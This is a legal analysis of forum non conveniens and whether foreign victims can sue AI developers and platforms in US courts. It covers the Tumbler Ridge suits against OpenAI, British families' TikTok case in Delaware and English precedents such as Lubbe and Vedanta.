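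Whytock tested whether the rule is really about convenience by analysing federal forum decisions statistically, holding constant the defendant's citizenship and where the conduct and injury took place. Judges were still about 25% more likely to dismiss a foreigner's case than an American's. The effect of nationality should have mostly disappeared if it mattered only as a sign of where the evidence and witnesses were. The effect was larger, 32.6%, among judges nominated by Republican presidents, and statistically undetectable among those nominated by Democrats. That partisan gap is hard to explain by where the witnesses live. The defendant's citizenship seemed to make no difference, which is odd if judges are mainly concerned with convenience. A regression can't account for everything a judge sees in a file, and Whytock says that more analysis is needed before drawing a firm conclusion.

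The judge then weighs the private interests of the parties and the interests of the public. The private factors are access to evidence, the power to compel unwilling witnesses, the cost of bringing willing ones, the chance to visit the scene, and whether the winner could enforce a judgment. The public factors include crowded courts, the burden on jurors with no connection to the dispute, each community's interest in deciding its own disputes, and the difficulty of applying foreign law.

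Whether an American court keeps a case against an AI developer depends a lot on what the trial will be about. Chat logs and safety test records can be sent abroad in seconds, so their location should matter little. Witnesses are harder to move. OpenAI objects that a Californian judge cannot compel witnesses from British Columbia, but a Canadian judge cannot simply order an engineer in San Francisco to appear either. If the main dispute is over what the company knew and which safeguards it rejected, the argument for keeping the case in California is strong. If the company accepts most of that and blames local doctors or police, the foreign court looks better. The defendant therefore has a reason to present the case as one about events abroad, and the plaintiff to present it as one about decisions at headquarters.

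In *Piper*, the U.S. Supreme Court also held that a judge may dismiss a case even if the foreign court would apply law less favourable to the plaintiffs. Scottish law had no strict product liability at the time, and the appeals court had thought this should prevent dismissal. The Supreme Court reasoned that plaintiffs naturally choose the court whose law suits them best, so if less favourable law elsewhere were enough to prevent dismissal, hardly any defendant could get a case dismissed. It also feared that crowded American courts would receive more foreign cases. Whytock later examined about eight million civil suits filed in federal trial courts since 1988. He found that transnational suits between citizens of different countries made up a small and shrinking share of the total, and that Americans had filed most of them.

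The plaintiffs also argued that a trial in the United States would give American manufacturers a stronger incentive to make safe products. The Court replied that the extra deterrence was likely to be insignificant. That reasoning makes sense if the manufacturer sells the same propeller at home, where injured Americans can sue over it. It may also be true of a chatbot that behaves much the same in Ohio and Ontario. It is much less convincing for a tool that a developer builds for a foreign police force, or for a model whose safeguards fail mainly in languages few Americans speak, because the foreign victims may be the only people with a claim.

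A trial judge has wide discretion over whether to keep a case or send it abroad, and an appeals court can overturn the decision only if the judge has clearly abused that discretion. Similar cases can therefore end differently.

### California and Delaware

California's leading case, *Stangvik v. Shiley* (1991), resembles a suit against an AI developer in its home courts. Families in Norway and Sweden sued a Californian company over heart valves that it had designed and made in California and that had allegedly failed in patients in Scandinavia. The trial judge stayed the suits, and California's Supreme Court approved. It held that a company's home state is presumed to be a convenient place to sue it, so the company must produce evidence to rebut this. But the presumption was not enough to keep the families' suits in California. The company had promised to accept Scandinavian jurisdiction,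 make its documents and employees available, and pay any final judgment. The court gave no weight to the less generous law of Norway and Sweden, and worried that keeping these cases would mean keeping more than a hundred similar ones. It also thought that suits by Californian patients would deter the company enough, as the US Supreme Court had assumed in *Piper*.

A stay is better for the plaintiff than a dismissal, because the California judge keeps the case open and can resume it if the foreign court refuses to hear it or the company breaks its promises.

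Delaware matters because many developers incorporated there. Its courts traditionally make a defendant prove that it would suffer "overwhelming hardship" if the case stayed where the plaintiff first filed it. In *Martinez v. DuPont* (2014), an Argentine widow alleged that her husband had inhaled asbestos while working at a textile plant owned by a DuPont subsidiary. DuPont won a dismissal even though its headquarters were in Delaware. The state's Supreme Court said that the hardship standard is demanding but not impossible to meet, and gave weight to the case's unsettled questions of Argentine law, which it thought Argentine judges should answer.

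Four years later, in *Aranda v. Philip Morris*, Argentine tobacco farmers blamed farm chemicals for their children's birth defects. The same court held that the lack of an alternative forum is only one factor to consider and does not automatically prevent dismissal. Delaware courts, like New York's, can therefore dismiss a case that no other court will hear, as Dodge and colleagues point out.

| | Federal courts | California | Delaware |
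|---|---|---|---|
| Must another court be available? | Yes, but the standard is low | Yes, but the standard is low | No, though it counts |
| How does the court treat a foreign plaintiff's choice? | It gets less deference than a US resident's | It gets less deference, but the company's home state is presumed convenient | The defendant must show overwhelming hardship if the plaintiff filed there first |
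| Leading case | *Piper* (1981) | *Stangvik* (1991) | *Martinez* (2014) |

None of these courts is clearly the best for foreign victims. Delaware's standard is the hardest for a defendant seeking dismissal to meet, but *Martinez* suggests that it is easier to meet when the injury, the witnesses and the governing law are all foreign. TikTok has asked a Delaware court to send abroad the British parents' suit over the choking "challenge". A few states are friendlier, including Washington and Oregon, which have refused to give foreign plaintiffs less deference than American ones, but few of the leading AI developers have their home court in either state.

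### The Salvadoran journalists and NSO

A recent case in San Francisco shows how much the plaintiffs' residence can matter, and how a suit differs when the defendant is sued outside its home court. NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells governments a spyware program called Pegasus, which can take over a phone without its owner noticing. In November 2022, journalists and other staff of El Faro, a Salvadoran news site, sued NSO in the federal court for Northern California. They said NSO's software had infected the phones of El Faro employees at least 226 times. California was not NSO's home court, but the plaintiffs sued there because Apple, which made their phones, is based in the state, and they believed NSO had used Apple's servers there.

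Judge James Donato dismissed the case against NSO in March 2024. The Northern District of California's *Order re Motion to Dismiss* (2024) describes it as "tailor made" for forum non conveniens, because software from Israel had hacked the phones of Salvadoran reporters working on Salvadoran stories. NSO's witnesses and documents were in Israel. Nearly all the plaintiffs lived in El Salvador, and they did not dispute that Israel was an adequate alternative. The judge saw no reason to burden a Californian jury with these events. But he had kept Apple's suit against NSO, because Apple had its headquarters, witnesses and servers in the district.

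On 8 July 2025, two of three Ninth Circuit judges set the dismissal aside in *Dada v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2025), identifying two errors. First, Donato appeared to have applied the standard for foreigners to the plaintiffs' choice of court. One plaintiff was an American citizen and two more lived in the United States, though none of them in Northern California, so their choice was entitled to less deference than a local resident's but more than a foreigner's. Second, he had faulted the plaintiffs for not showing that there was evidence in California or that a trial there would be cheaper, but NSO had to prove that the case belonged elsewhere.

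Judge Bridget Bade dissented. She thought Donato had given less deference to the plaintiffs' choice of court only because they did not live in the district, which she believed the law allows. She also thought NSO had already met its burden by showing that its evidence was in Israel, and she called the allegations about Apple's Californian servers speculative. The majority told Donato to decide again under the correct standard. It did not hold that California was the right place for the trial, and its ruling is not precedent for later cases.

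Google and Microsoft had supported the journalists. In a brief quoted in Courthouse News' *Ninth Circuit revives El Salvador journalists' suit against Israeli spyware firm* (2025), they argued that companies that enable illegal access to their products should answer for it in American courts. Google might take a different position on American jurisdiction if a foreigner sued it over Gemini.

NSO renewed its motion, and on 30 September 2026 the trial court dismissed the case again, this time for lack of personal jurisdiction. The journalists had argued that the attacks exploited infrastructure in California (Smalley 2026, *Judge dismisses spyware case brought by Salvadoran journalists targeted with Pegasus*). Their lawyers at the Knight First Amendment Institute announced an appeal in *Court Dismisses Journalists' Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*, and the institute's *Dada v. NSO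 Group* page lists the appeal briefing as still under way.

A Californian developer could not win on that ground in California, and most of Donato's reasons for sending the case away would also count for less. The developer's engineers and records would be in the state, and a Californian jury would be judging a Californian company. The 2025 ruling helps foreign victims only if somebody who lives in the United States sues with them. In *Carijano v. Occidental* (2011), the Ninth Circuit held that foreign co-plaintiffs do not weaken the deference owed to an American plaintiff's choice of court. Indigenous Peruvians and a Californian environmental group had sued an oil company in Los Angeles, where it then had its headquarters, over pollution of the Peruvians' rivers. The appeals court reversed the dismissal, and the parties later settled. Lawyers for foreign chatbot users may therefore look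 for an American user with the same complaint.

### What happens after a dismissal

Bhopal is the best-known case that an American judge sent abroad. On the night of 2 December 1984, methyl isocyanate gas leaked from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India. It killed more than 2,000 people within days and many more later, and it injured hundreds of thousands. The American company Union Carbide owned 50.9% of the plant's owner, Union Carbide India. American lawyers flew to India to sign up clients, and soon 145 suits were pending before Judge John Keenan in New York. India's parliament made the government the victims' sole representative, and the government also sued in New York.

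The Indian government argued that its own courts were too slow and too inexperienced in complex tort cases to do the victims justice, while the American company praised those courts. In May 1986 Keenan sided with the company. Indian engineers had done most of the plant's detailed design and had run it, most of the records and witnesses were in India, and India had a much greater interest than New York in how the plant was regulated. He wrote that keeping the case would be "yet another example of imperialism".

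He attached three conditions. Union Carbide had to accept the jurisdiction of India's courts and give up any defence that the claims were brought too late. It had to agree to pay a final Indian judgment if the proceedings met minimal standards of due process. And it had to submit to American-style discovery, which would have given the victims access to far more of its documents than Indian procedure did.

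Union Carbide appealed against the second and third conditions, and in January 1987 the federal appeals court in New York removed both while upholding the dismissal. The court considered the promise to pay unnecessary, because New York law already provided for enforcing foreign judgments, and thought the reference to minimal due process could cause confusion. It found the discovery condition unfair because the condition bound only Union Carbide. The victims lost the procedural advantage that had made an American court most useful to them, and kept only the company's agreement to appear in India.

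The Indian government had already sued again in Bhopal, seeking more than $3 billion. The case never reached a trial on liability. In December 1987 a local judge ordered Union Carbide to pay interim compensation of 3.5 billion rupees, then about $270 million, and a higher court reduced the sum the following year. In February 1989, while both sides were appealing, India's Supreme Court approved a $470 million settlement of every claim. The authorities eventually recognised more than half a million victims, so the settlement came to less than $1,000 each. In 2023 the Supreme Court refused the government's request to reopen the settlement and make the company pay more.

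The victims might not have received more in New York, since the parent company had a serious argument that its subsidiary was responsible. But unlike most plaintiffs, they had a government with its own lawyers and strong reasons to continue, and it took the case to another court after the dismissal. After a similar dismissal, a family suing over a chatbot would have to find a new lawyer, possibly pay in advance, and start again in a court that might award much less.

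Most plaintiffs whose cases are sent abroad seem not to file again there. David Robertson (1987), in *Forum Non Conveniens in America and England*, surveyed lawyers whose clients' cases had been dismissed for forum non conveniens. According to Cassandra Robertson, he found that only 18% of the personal injury plaintiffs and 20% of the commercial ones had filed again abroad. Hardly any reached trial there, and he called the idea that such dismissals leave the outcome open "a rather fantastic fiction". The survey is almost forty years old, and the lawyers may not have known everything their former clients did later. Some of the plaintiffs who did not file again may also have received settlements. Still, no comparable survey appears to have contradicted it, and some defendants behave as if it were right. Cassandra Robertson gives the example of one that asked an American court to dismiss a case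 because the plaintiff would find it easier to enforce a judgment in Hong Kong, which it would probably not have pointed out if it expected the plaintiff to sue there.

Dismissals are common. Robertson cites Whytock's finding that federal judges granted 47% of the requests for dismissal in his sample of published decisions, and her own check of decisions reported in 2009 found a rate just above 40%. The rate was notably higher when a foreigner sued an American defendant, as nearly every foreign victim of an American developer would. Published decisions leave out cases that settled before a ruling or in which the defendant never raised the issue, so these figures are a poor guide to any one plaintiff's odds.

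More recently, individuals have sued the Israeli spyware company NSO in American courts. Berger (2026), in *Litigating Commercial Spyware*, found three such suits and describes how judges repeatedly pointed to Israel as the better place to sue. He then searched Israeli court records and press reports and found four cases against NSO there. Most of the files were secret under gag orders issued in the name of national security, but he concluded from the available records and interviews with lawyers that these suits had largely failed. An American judge applying *Piper* would probably still call Israel's courts adequate, because they offer a remedy in principle.

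Most defendants willingly risk losing in a foreign court, but occasionally a company regrets having its case sent abroad. Texaco persuaded a New York court to send a pollution case to Ecuador, where the plaintiffs filed again and won a huge judgment.

### What users agree to

A user's contract can decide where a case goes before a judge weighs any of these factors. In *Atlantic Marine* (2013), the Supreme Court held that, in all but exceptional cases, judges should enforce a valid clause that chooses a court. If the clause names a foreign or state court, a federal judge enforces it by dismissing the case under forum non conveniens. The judge does not consider the parties' own convenience, because they gave up the right to call the chosen court inconvenient when they signed.

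AI developers' terms differ on where and how users can bring claims. In 2025 OpenAI's terms for people outside Europe required private arbitration unless users opted out within 30 days of signing up. In arbitration, an arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge and jury, discovery is usually narrower, and users cannot join a class action. In their consumer terms, Anthropic chose the courts of San Francisco, Google chose those of Santa Clara County, where it has its headquarters, and xAI chose those of Texas. EU law generally lets consumers in the European Union sue in their home country, regardless of the contract.

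An arbitration clause takes away most of what draws foreign plaintiffs to the United States, but a clause naming the developer's home court can help them keep a case there. If Google's terms require a user in Brazil to sue in Santa Clara County, and she does, Google will struggle to argue that Santa Clara County is inconvenient. It could still cite the public interests, such as the burden on jurors, but under *Atlantic Marine* these will rarely outweigh a valid clause.

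Ordinary contract law determines whether a clause binds a user. The company must have given adequate notice of the clause, which xAI had not done in the Californian privacy case, and the claim must fall within the clause's wording. Many of the people allegedly harmed by chatbots are teenagers, and Californian law generally lets minors cancel their contracts. An estate suing on behalf of a user who has died usually takes over the user's contract. A parent suing for her own loss has a better argument that she never agreed to anything, though courts differ on such claims.

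An injured stranger is in the strongest position, because a contract normally binds only the people who made it. The person who shot Maya Gebala had accepted OpenAI's terms, but that did not make her a party to them. The main exceptions cover people who act through an agent or who rely on the contract for their own claim. A bystander who sues for negligence does neither. She claims that the company owed her a duty under the general law, not under its agreement with the user. OpenAI therefore has to rely on forum non conveniens, rather than a clause in its terms, to move Gebala's case to Canada.

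## How are the first suits by foreign victims against OpenAI and TikTok going?

In September 2026, OpenAI asked for the Tumbler Ridge cases to be heard in British Columbia, and the judge had apparently not ruled by 6 December. Earlier, in January, a Delaware judge heard TikTok's argument for sending the British parents' case to the United Kingdom, but does not seem to have decided it. Neither dispute yet shows whether an American court will keep a case of this kind, although the Canadian dispute has already led to an order to publish evidence that OpenAI wanted to keep secret.

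### From one Canadian claim to 38 Californian ones

The dispute goes back to June 2025, when OpenAI closed Jesse Van Rootselaar's account without telling the police. Its automated system had flagged the account for "gun violence activity and planning", a phrase from Maya Gebala's complaint quoted in *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026). According to the plaintiffs, OpenAI's Intelligence and Investigations team recommended telling the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), which polices Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI says it learned of her second account only after the shooting. The plaintiffs reply that closing the first account meant little because the company gave users clear instructions for opening another, as Chiang (2026) reports in *Tumbler Ridge families likely to seek US$1 billion in lawsuit against OpenAI*.

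On 10 February 2026, Van Rootselaar killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home, and then five students and an educational assistant at the school. The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026) reports that 27 people were injured. The New York Times (2026) mentions only two students who survived being shot, so most of the others were apparently hurt in other ways.

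Maya, her mother and her sister filed the first claim a month later, in the Supreme Court of British Columbia. They accused OpenAI of negligence for putting user engagement ahead of safety, releasing the chatbot without enough testing and failing to report the shooter, according to *Broader remedies, no caps on damages* (Mach, 2026), an interview with their lawyer John Rice. The family soon withdrew the claim. Rice's Vancouver firm then teamed up with the American firm Edelson.

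The seven federal suits of 29 April added more ambitious claims. According to Edelson's list, they allege negligence, wrongful death and product liability, and also accuse OpenAI and Sam Altman of aiding and abetting the shooting and breaking California's Unfair Competition Law. The week before, Altman had apologised to the town for not alerting the police, but Maya's mother, Cia Edmonds, rejected the apology as "empty". The firm's founder, Jay Edelson, said he would ask a jury for more than $1 billion. He admitted that even that sum would not greatly affect the finances of a company that investors had just valued at $852 billion, and said the main aim was to get a dangerous product off the market.

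The two sides also tried mediation, in which a neutral person helps them look for a settlement, but it failed. The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026) reports that British Columbia's premier, David Eby, blamed OpenAI for walking away and said this led to the next round of suits. That can only be part of the explanation, because the plaintiffs' lawyers had already said by July that they planned to file more than two dozen further cases.

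Thirty more people who had been present at the shooting, including students, teachers and a principal, sued on 2 September. Their complaints repeat the earlier claims and also allege that the safety team's recommendation went to OpenAI's global affairs department, which handles public relations and politics under Chris Lehane, and that Lehane or someone working under him overruled it. One complaint makes this accusation "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but cannot yet prove. Lehane is not a defendant. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane had been involved in the original decision. Kwon said that the investigators and the legal department report to him, and that public relations plays no part in such decisions.

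The province filed its own suit in San Francisco on 21 September, after announcing its plans in July. Weichel (2026), in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, quotes the suit's central claim: "One telephone call to the RCMP could have prevented the tragedy." The province also says that OpenAI advertised ChatGPT as safe for minors and the public when its protections were inadequate. Any money the province wins will go to the town, partly to replace the school where the shooting happened. OpenAI responded with a brief statement of sympathy and promised to keep working with governments and police.

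### Should the cases go to British Columbia?

OpenAI had made its forum argument by 2 September, when the 30 new plaintiffs sued, and had filed dozens of motions by 18 September. British Columbia's courts are available, since Gebala's family first sued there.

Some plaintiffs have a stronger argument than others that British Columbia offers no adequate remedy. *Piper* left an exception for a foreign remedy so poor that it amounts to none. If the plaintiffs' lawyers are right about British Columbia's wrongful death law, the bereaved parents could argue that the exception covers them. Gebala could not, because she would recover something there, even if it were far less than in California. A judge could in theory keep some cases and send away the rest, but then courts in two countries would have to examine the same decision by OpenAI.

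If the judge accepts British Columbia as an adequate forum, she has to weigh the factors for and against moving the cases, starting with the witnesses. According to MLex, OpenAI's list of people in British Columbia includes the victims and the shooter, but these should count for little. The victims chose to sue in California, and the shooter is dead, so the best remaining evidence of her thinking may be her conversations with ChatGPT, which OpenAI holds. The police, clinicians and teachers should count for more, because OpenAI will want to show what other people knew about Van Rootselaar and what they could have done.

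The plaintiffs need testimony from the employees who read the account and the managers who decided not to report it. The allegation about Lehane has made this group larger and more important. If the plaintiffs say his department overruled the investigators and Kwon denies it, a jury will have to decide whom to believe, and the witnesses who can settle the question are current or former OpenAI staff. OpenAI's firm denial has helped make its internal decision-making a central dispute, which supports holding the trial near its headquarters.

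When reporters asked why the province had sued in the United States, Attorney General Niki Sharma said that was where OpenAI had decided not to report the shooter. This is a good argument, but a similar one failed in *Stangvik*, where Scandinavian families sued over heart valves from California. The Tumbler Ridge claims depend more on what happened at headquarters than those product claims did, because the families complain mainly that people there mishandled a warning about one particular person.

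Neither a Californian nor a Canadian court could subpoena witnesses in the other country, meaning order them to testify or hand over documents. A Californian judge can instead send a letter of request asking a Canadian court to take a police officer's evidence, and Canadian courts often agree. For foreign cases, a US statute lets federal judges order people in their districts to give evidence. Both routes are slower than a subpoena and need a second judge's consent. A jury would also probably see the Canadian witnesses only on video, which matters if OpenAI's defence is that the police or the doctors were at fault.

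The province's suit makes this a little easier for OpenAI, because it exposes British Columbia's own files to discovery. But the RCMP is a federal force, and the province's school districts and health authorities are separate legal bodies, so many of the records OpenAI wants will belong to organizations that are not part of the case.

In a motion quoted by Weichel, OpenAI argues on public interest grounds that British Columbia's interest in understanding the shooting "far outweighs California's generalized interest in regulating companies headquartered in the state". It also warns that the suits will overlap with Canada's own examination of its institutions. This understates California's interest, which goes beyond the location of OpenAI's headquarters. Californians use ChatGPT too, and if OpenAI has a bad procedure for handling threats, the next victims could be Californians.

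OpenAI could reply, following *Piper*, that foreign suits would add little deterrence because American plaintiffs are already challenging how it reviews dangerous accounts. In one of Edelson's other suits, a woman says that ChatGPT helped her former partner harass her, and that a human reviewer restored his account after the safety system flagged it for "mass casualty weapons".

OpenAI is asking a judge to protect British Columbia's right to examine its own police, clinics and gun laws at home, but the province has itself sued and said that it would rather have the case heard in San Francisco. That should weaken OpenAI's argument considerably, but it does not settle the matter. Judge Keenan sent the Bhopal case to India even though India's government had sued in New York. A government may choose a foreign court because it expects more money there, while its citizens would still benefit from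 a trial at home. British Columbia's better argument is that nobody in Canada took part in OpenAI's decision, whereas Indian staff had run the Bhopal plant.

Rice told Mach that what his clients could recover in British Columbia was "massively dwarfed" by what California offers. That remark may help OpenAI, because a judge may give a foreigner's choice of court even less deference than usual if the reason seems to be a bigger award. Jay Edelson's reasons fit the test better. He said that the witnesses are in California and that the case will move faster there.

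The plaintiffs seem better placed than the families in *Piper* or *Stangvik*, mainly because much of the argument is about one decision made at headquarters. A dismissal still wouldn't be surprising, because federal judges often grant these requests. If the cases go to Canada, the plaintiffs should have time to file again, because British Columbia normally allows two years to sue.

### The order to publish the chat logs

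On 3 December Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley denied a different request from OpenAI and Altman, to keep the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT sealed. American courts presume that the public may see court records, so a party that wants secrecy has to give specific and compelling reasons. Corley found that the defendants had not done so, according to The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026). The magazine Mother Jones had published parts of the conversations in the autumn, and Corley called a blanket seal "particularly inappropriate" when so much was public.

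She ordered the release of the records on 8 December, with narrow exceptions. The conversations about weapons and explosives, which the plaintiffs had asked her to withhold, will not be made public, and she gave the parties 14 days to meet about a limited proposal for filing them under seal. She refused the plaintiffs' request to also redact possible sexual content involving a minor, reasoning that the cases are largely about how ChatGPT responded to someone who said she was a minor with mental-health problems.

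Some of the order's reasoning bears on where the cases belong, though the order does not decide that question. To justify secrecy, OpenAI had relied on British Columbia's privacy law and the RCMP's continuing investigation. Corley replied that neither the police nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that the province opposed it. The requests had been pending for more than a month, and nobody from British Columbia had claimed a privacy interest. The forum motion also relies on OpenAI's account of what is good for British Columbia, and Corley has now shown that she will check such an account against what the province's lawyers tell her. Her description of the central issue is closer to the plaintiffs' version of the case than to OpenAI's, but one sentence in an order about secrecy is weak evidence of how she will weigh a dozen other factors.

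OpenAI had also cited the Stored Communications Act, a US law that restricts the disclosure of users' electronic messages. Corley said the company had not shown that the law applies to ChatGPT. If other judges agree, developers will have one less reason to refuse a bereaved family or a foreign government that asks for a dead user's conversations.

Sharma said in September that British Columbia had asked OpenAI for the chat history and that the company had refused. The province and the public will now be able to read most of it, and the records will remain public even if Corley later sends the cases to Canada. They won't show who at OpenAI recommended what in June 2025. The plaintiffs need discovery to learn that, and if the cases move, they will have to rely on Canadian procedure or on whatever conditions Corley attaches.

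### The British parents and TikTok

Five British families are suing TikTok and associated companies in Delaware over their children's deaths. They are the first families from the UK to do so in an American court, according to The Independent's *Five British families sue TikTok over deaths of their children*. They allege that TikTok's recommendation algorithms promoted dangerous material to the children, including videos linked to the choking "challenge". One of the parents, Ellen Roome, believes that her son Jools, who died in April 2022 aged 14, had taken part in an online challenge.

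TikTok says that it has blocked the challenge since 2020 and has never found evidence that it was trending on the platform. It also says that it removes 99% of the material it finds in breach of its rules on dangerous behaviour before anyone reports it. That figure excludes material TikTok never found, so it is weak evidence of what these children saw.

The parents don't know what their children saw either. They say TikTok has repeatedly refused to release the account data for the period before the deaths, while TikTok says it complies with Britain's strict data protection laws. Some of the data may no longer exist. Roome has campaigned for a "Jools' Law" that would automatically preserve a child's online data after a death, and Beeban Kidron, a member of the House of Lords, proposed it as an amendment to a crime bill. Preserving the data would not by itself give parents access to it, and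 the families are relying on American discovery for that. If TikTok loses its motion to dismiss, the court can force it to hand over the children's data and its internal records.

The suit also covers the death of a young person in the United States (Montgomery, 2026, *TikTok Ties to UK Argued Before Del. Judge*). The court heard the motion on 16 January 2026. According to *British Families' TikTok Lawsuit Reaches Key Test in Delaware*, a short summary by the news aggregator Particle.news, TikTok argued that the dispute belongs in the UK and that American law protects it in any case. The families replied that TikTok's owner, ByteDance, is incorporated in Delaware. The judge reserved the decision, and news outlets do not appear to have reported one in the almost eleven months since.

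TikTok has a serious argument for moving the case. The British children lived, used the app and died in the UK, so their families, doctors, schools and phones were there too. Delaware is also a less natural place for the trial than San Francisco is for OpenAI's. ByteDance's top company is registered in the Cayman Islands, and the Delaware corporation is an American subsidiary. Companies often incorporate in Delaware without having engineers or offices there, so most of the evidence about the algorithm is probably elsewhere.

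But even after *Martinez*, TikTok has to show overwhelming hardship, and it is hard to see what would qualify for a company of its size. The claim over the American death also helps the families. If that claim stays in Delaware, TikTok will have to produce evidence there about how it recommends videos, and much of that evidence would also be relevant to the British claims.

### Why there are so few other suits

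Few other foreign victims seem to have sued an AI developer in its home court. Kristie Carrier has sued in San Francisco, and the magazine that published Mach's interview reports that an Ontario recruiter is suing OpenAI, alleging that its product's unsafe design drove him into a mental-health crisis. Before the September filings, Bond counted more than 30 American suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harm involving chatbot users. With the 30 new ones added, suits over Tumbler Ridge make up roughly half of the total, and only a handful of foreign plaintiffs are suing over anything else. Nearly all the foreign plaintiffs are Canadian. No comparable suit from a poor country, or from one with a repressive government, has attracted much attention.

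One reason may be that chatbots are new and such cases take time to prepare. Another is that victims have to find out that a chatbot was involved. A parent may discover a dead child's conversations on a phone, but someone attacked by a stranger usually wouldn't know what the attacker had typed. Few victims will start with an admission like the one in the Tumbler Ridge case, where the families learned about the closed account soon after the shooting and OpenAI then publicly acknowledged that its staff had reviewed the account and had not called the police.

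### How the two disputes differ

Both disputes are partly about information. British Columbia and the British parents each asked a company what its product had told or shown a young person, got no answer, and sued in a court that could order the company to give one. OpenAI and TikTok have responded with much the same arguments, that the evidence is abroad and that the foreign legal system works perfectly well.

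The plaintiffs accuse OpenAI and TikTok of different kinds of failure, however. OpenAI's staff allegedly argued over a particular user, so that case may depend on the memories and messages of a few employees. The British parents blame a TikTok system that chose videos for millions of people. They will need engineering records and the children's viewing histories to connect that system to each death, and they don't yet have either.

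TikTok also has a stronger claim to Section 230 protection than OpenAI would, because other people made the videos, while ChatGPT generated its own side of the conversations. TikTok's protection is still uncertain. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), the federal appeals court that covers Delaware held that Section 230 did not protect the app's own recommendation of "Blackout Challenge" videos to a ten-year-old American girl who died. Delaware's state judges do not have to follow that ruling.

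The British parents have no government suing alongside them, which may hurt them when the court decides where the case should be heard. When OpenAI argues that British Columbia has the greater interest in holding the trial at home, the province's lawyers can contradict it. If TikTok makes the same argument about Britain, only the families will be there to dispute it.

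## Will an English court hear a claim against a British company for harm abroad?

The British parents sued TikTok in Delaware. Miners, farmers and factory workers have also sued abroad, bringing claims against British companies in London since the 1990s over injuries in Africa and Asia.

A claimant can serve a claim on an English company at its English office without the court's permission, wherever the injury happened. The company will then usually ask for a stay, arguing that the courts of the country where the injury happened are a better place for the trial.

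### The *Spiliada* test

English judges decide such requests with a test from *Spiliada v Cansulex* (1987), a decision of the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. In the first stage, the company has to show that another court is available and clearly more appropriate than the English one. The judge considers where the witnesses and documents are, which country's law applies, where the parties live or do business, and where the wrong and the harm occurred. If the company fails, the case normally stays in England.

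If the company succeeds, the judge will order a stay unless the claimant can prove a real risk that she would not get substantial justice in the other country. This second stage is hard for claimants to win. Lord Bingham explained, in a judgment printed in full in the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat's *UK Victory for African Asbestos Victims* (2000), that a claimant generally has to take the foreign court as she finds it, so higher damages, better procedures or longer deadlines in England are not enough. The Tumbler Ridge families' complaint about the damages available in British Columbia would probably not help them much at this stage.

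The English test is more favourable to foreign victims than the American one in two other ways. English courts have no rule that a foreigner's choice of court deserves less deference, and they disregard the public interest except where it overlaps with the interests of the parties and the ends of justice. An English judge would give no weight to OpenAI's argument that British Columbia has the greater interest in understanding the shooting, but would still take into account that the police witnesses are there.

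### When poverty keeps a case in England

Edward Connelly was an engineer at the Rössing uranium mine in Namibia, which belonged to a subsidiary of the British mining group RTZ. Throat cancer, which he blamed on radioactive dust, left him unable to speak, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Miner wins House of Lords case* (1997). He could get legal aid to sue in Britain but not in Namibia.

The House of Lords thought Namibia was the more appropriate forum. Lord Goff said that a lack of legal aid abroad is not normally a reason to refuse a stay, because many smaller countries cannot afford it. He said a person hurt in an ordinary car accident in such a country should not be able to avoid its courts for that reason alone. But most of the judges found Connelly's case exceptional because it was too technical to try without lawyers and scientific experts, and he would have had neither in Namibia.

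*Lubbe v Cape* (2000) applied this reasoning to more than 3,000 people, nearly all of them South Africans, who said that asbestos had made them ill or killed their relatives. Cape, an English company, had mined and processed asbestos in South Africa, mostly through subsidiaries, but by the time they sued it had no assets there. The claims required evidence of what the parent company had known and done, much of which would be in its own offices. They also required evidence of each victim's illness, exposure and losses, nearly all of which was in South Africa.

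The first suit had only five claimants, and Lord Bingham accepted that a court could reasonably have kept it in England at the first stage. When thousands more people joined, the medical evidence became a much larger part of the case, and South Africa was then clearly the more appropriate place for the trial.

The claimants won at the second stage, where the House of Lords unanimously refused a stay. South Africa's Legal Aid Board had stopped paying for personal injury claims in November 1999. South African lawyers could work for a fee payable only if they won, but the claimants' witnesses said that no firm with the right expertise could afford to carry such a case for years, and Cape had no convincing evidence to the contrary. Cape had offered a legal centre in Johannesburg £2.5 million to represent the people suing it, according to the International Ban Asbestos Secretariat, which campaigns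 against asbestos.

These decisions show the largest difference between English and American law. Under *Piper*, a foreign court is usually adequate if it offers some remedy in principle. An English judge will also ask whether the claimants could afford to pursue that remedy.

### How European law removed the doctrine

The European Court of Justice's *Owusu v Jackson* (2005) arose from an accident in Jamaica that severely injured a British tourist, Andrew Owusu. He sued in England, and the defendants included several Jamaican companies and an Englishman who had let him a holiday villa. European jurisdiction rules let claimants sue a defendant in the country where the defendant was domiciled, which for a company means roughly where it is based. The court held that an English judge could not use forum non conveniens to decline such a case, even if a court outside Europe was better suited to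 hear it, because the doctrine made jurisdiction less predictable. In its *Review of the Brussels I Regulation (EC 44/2001)*, the UK government regretted that the ruling had largely disabled a valuable procedure.

For the next fifteen years, an English company could argue that a claim had no legal basis, but it could not have the claim stayed on the ground that another country was more suitable. This also made it easier to bring foreign companies into English cases. Claimants need permission to serve a claim on a company abroad, and one way to get it is to sue an English company, known as the anchor defendant, in the same case.

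The claimants must show that they have a real claim against the anchor, that it is reasonable for an English court to try that claim, and that the foreign company is a necessary or proper party to it. They also need a real prospect of success against the foreign company. England must be the proper place for the combined case, unless there is a real risk that the claimants would not get substantial justice elsewhere.

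### *Vedanta* and the mine's owner

In *Vedanta*, Zambian villagers used the English parent company as an anchor for their claim against Konkola Copper Mines, the Zambian subsidiary that ran the mine. The companies objected that the villagers had sued Vedanta only to reach Konkola. The judges accepted that this was one of the reasons, but found the claim against Vedanta genuine because the villagers also wanted damages from it, since they had grounds to fear that Konkola would be unable to pay. The UK Supreme Court also agreed that there was a real issue to try about whether Vedanta's part in running the mine gave it a duty of care.

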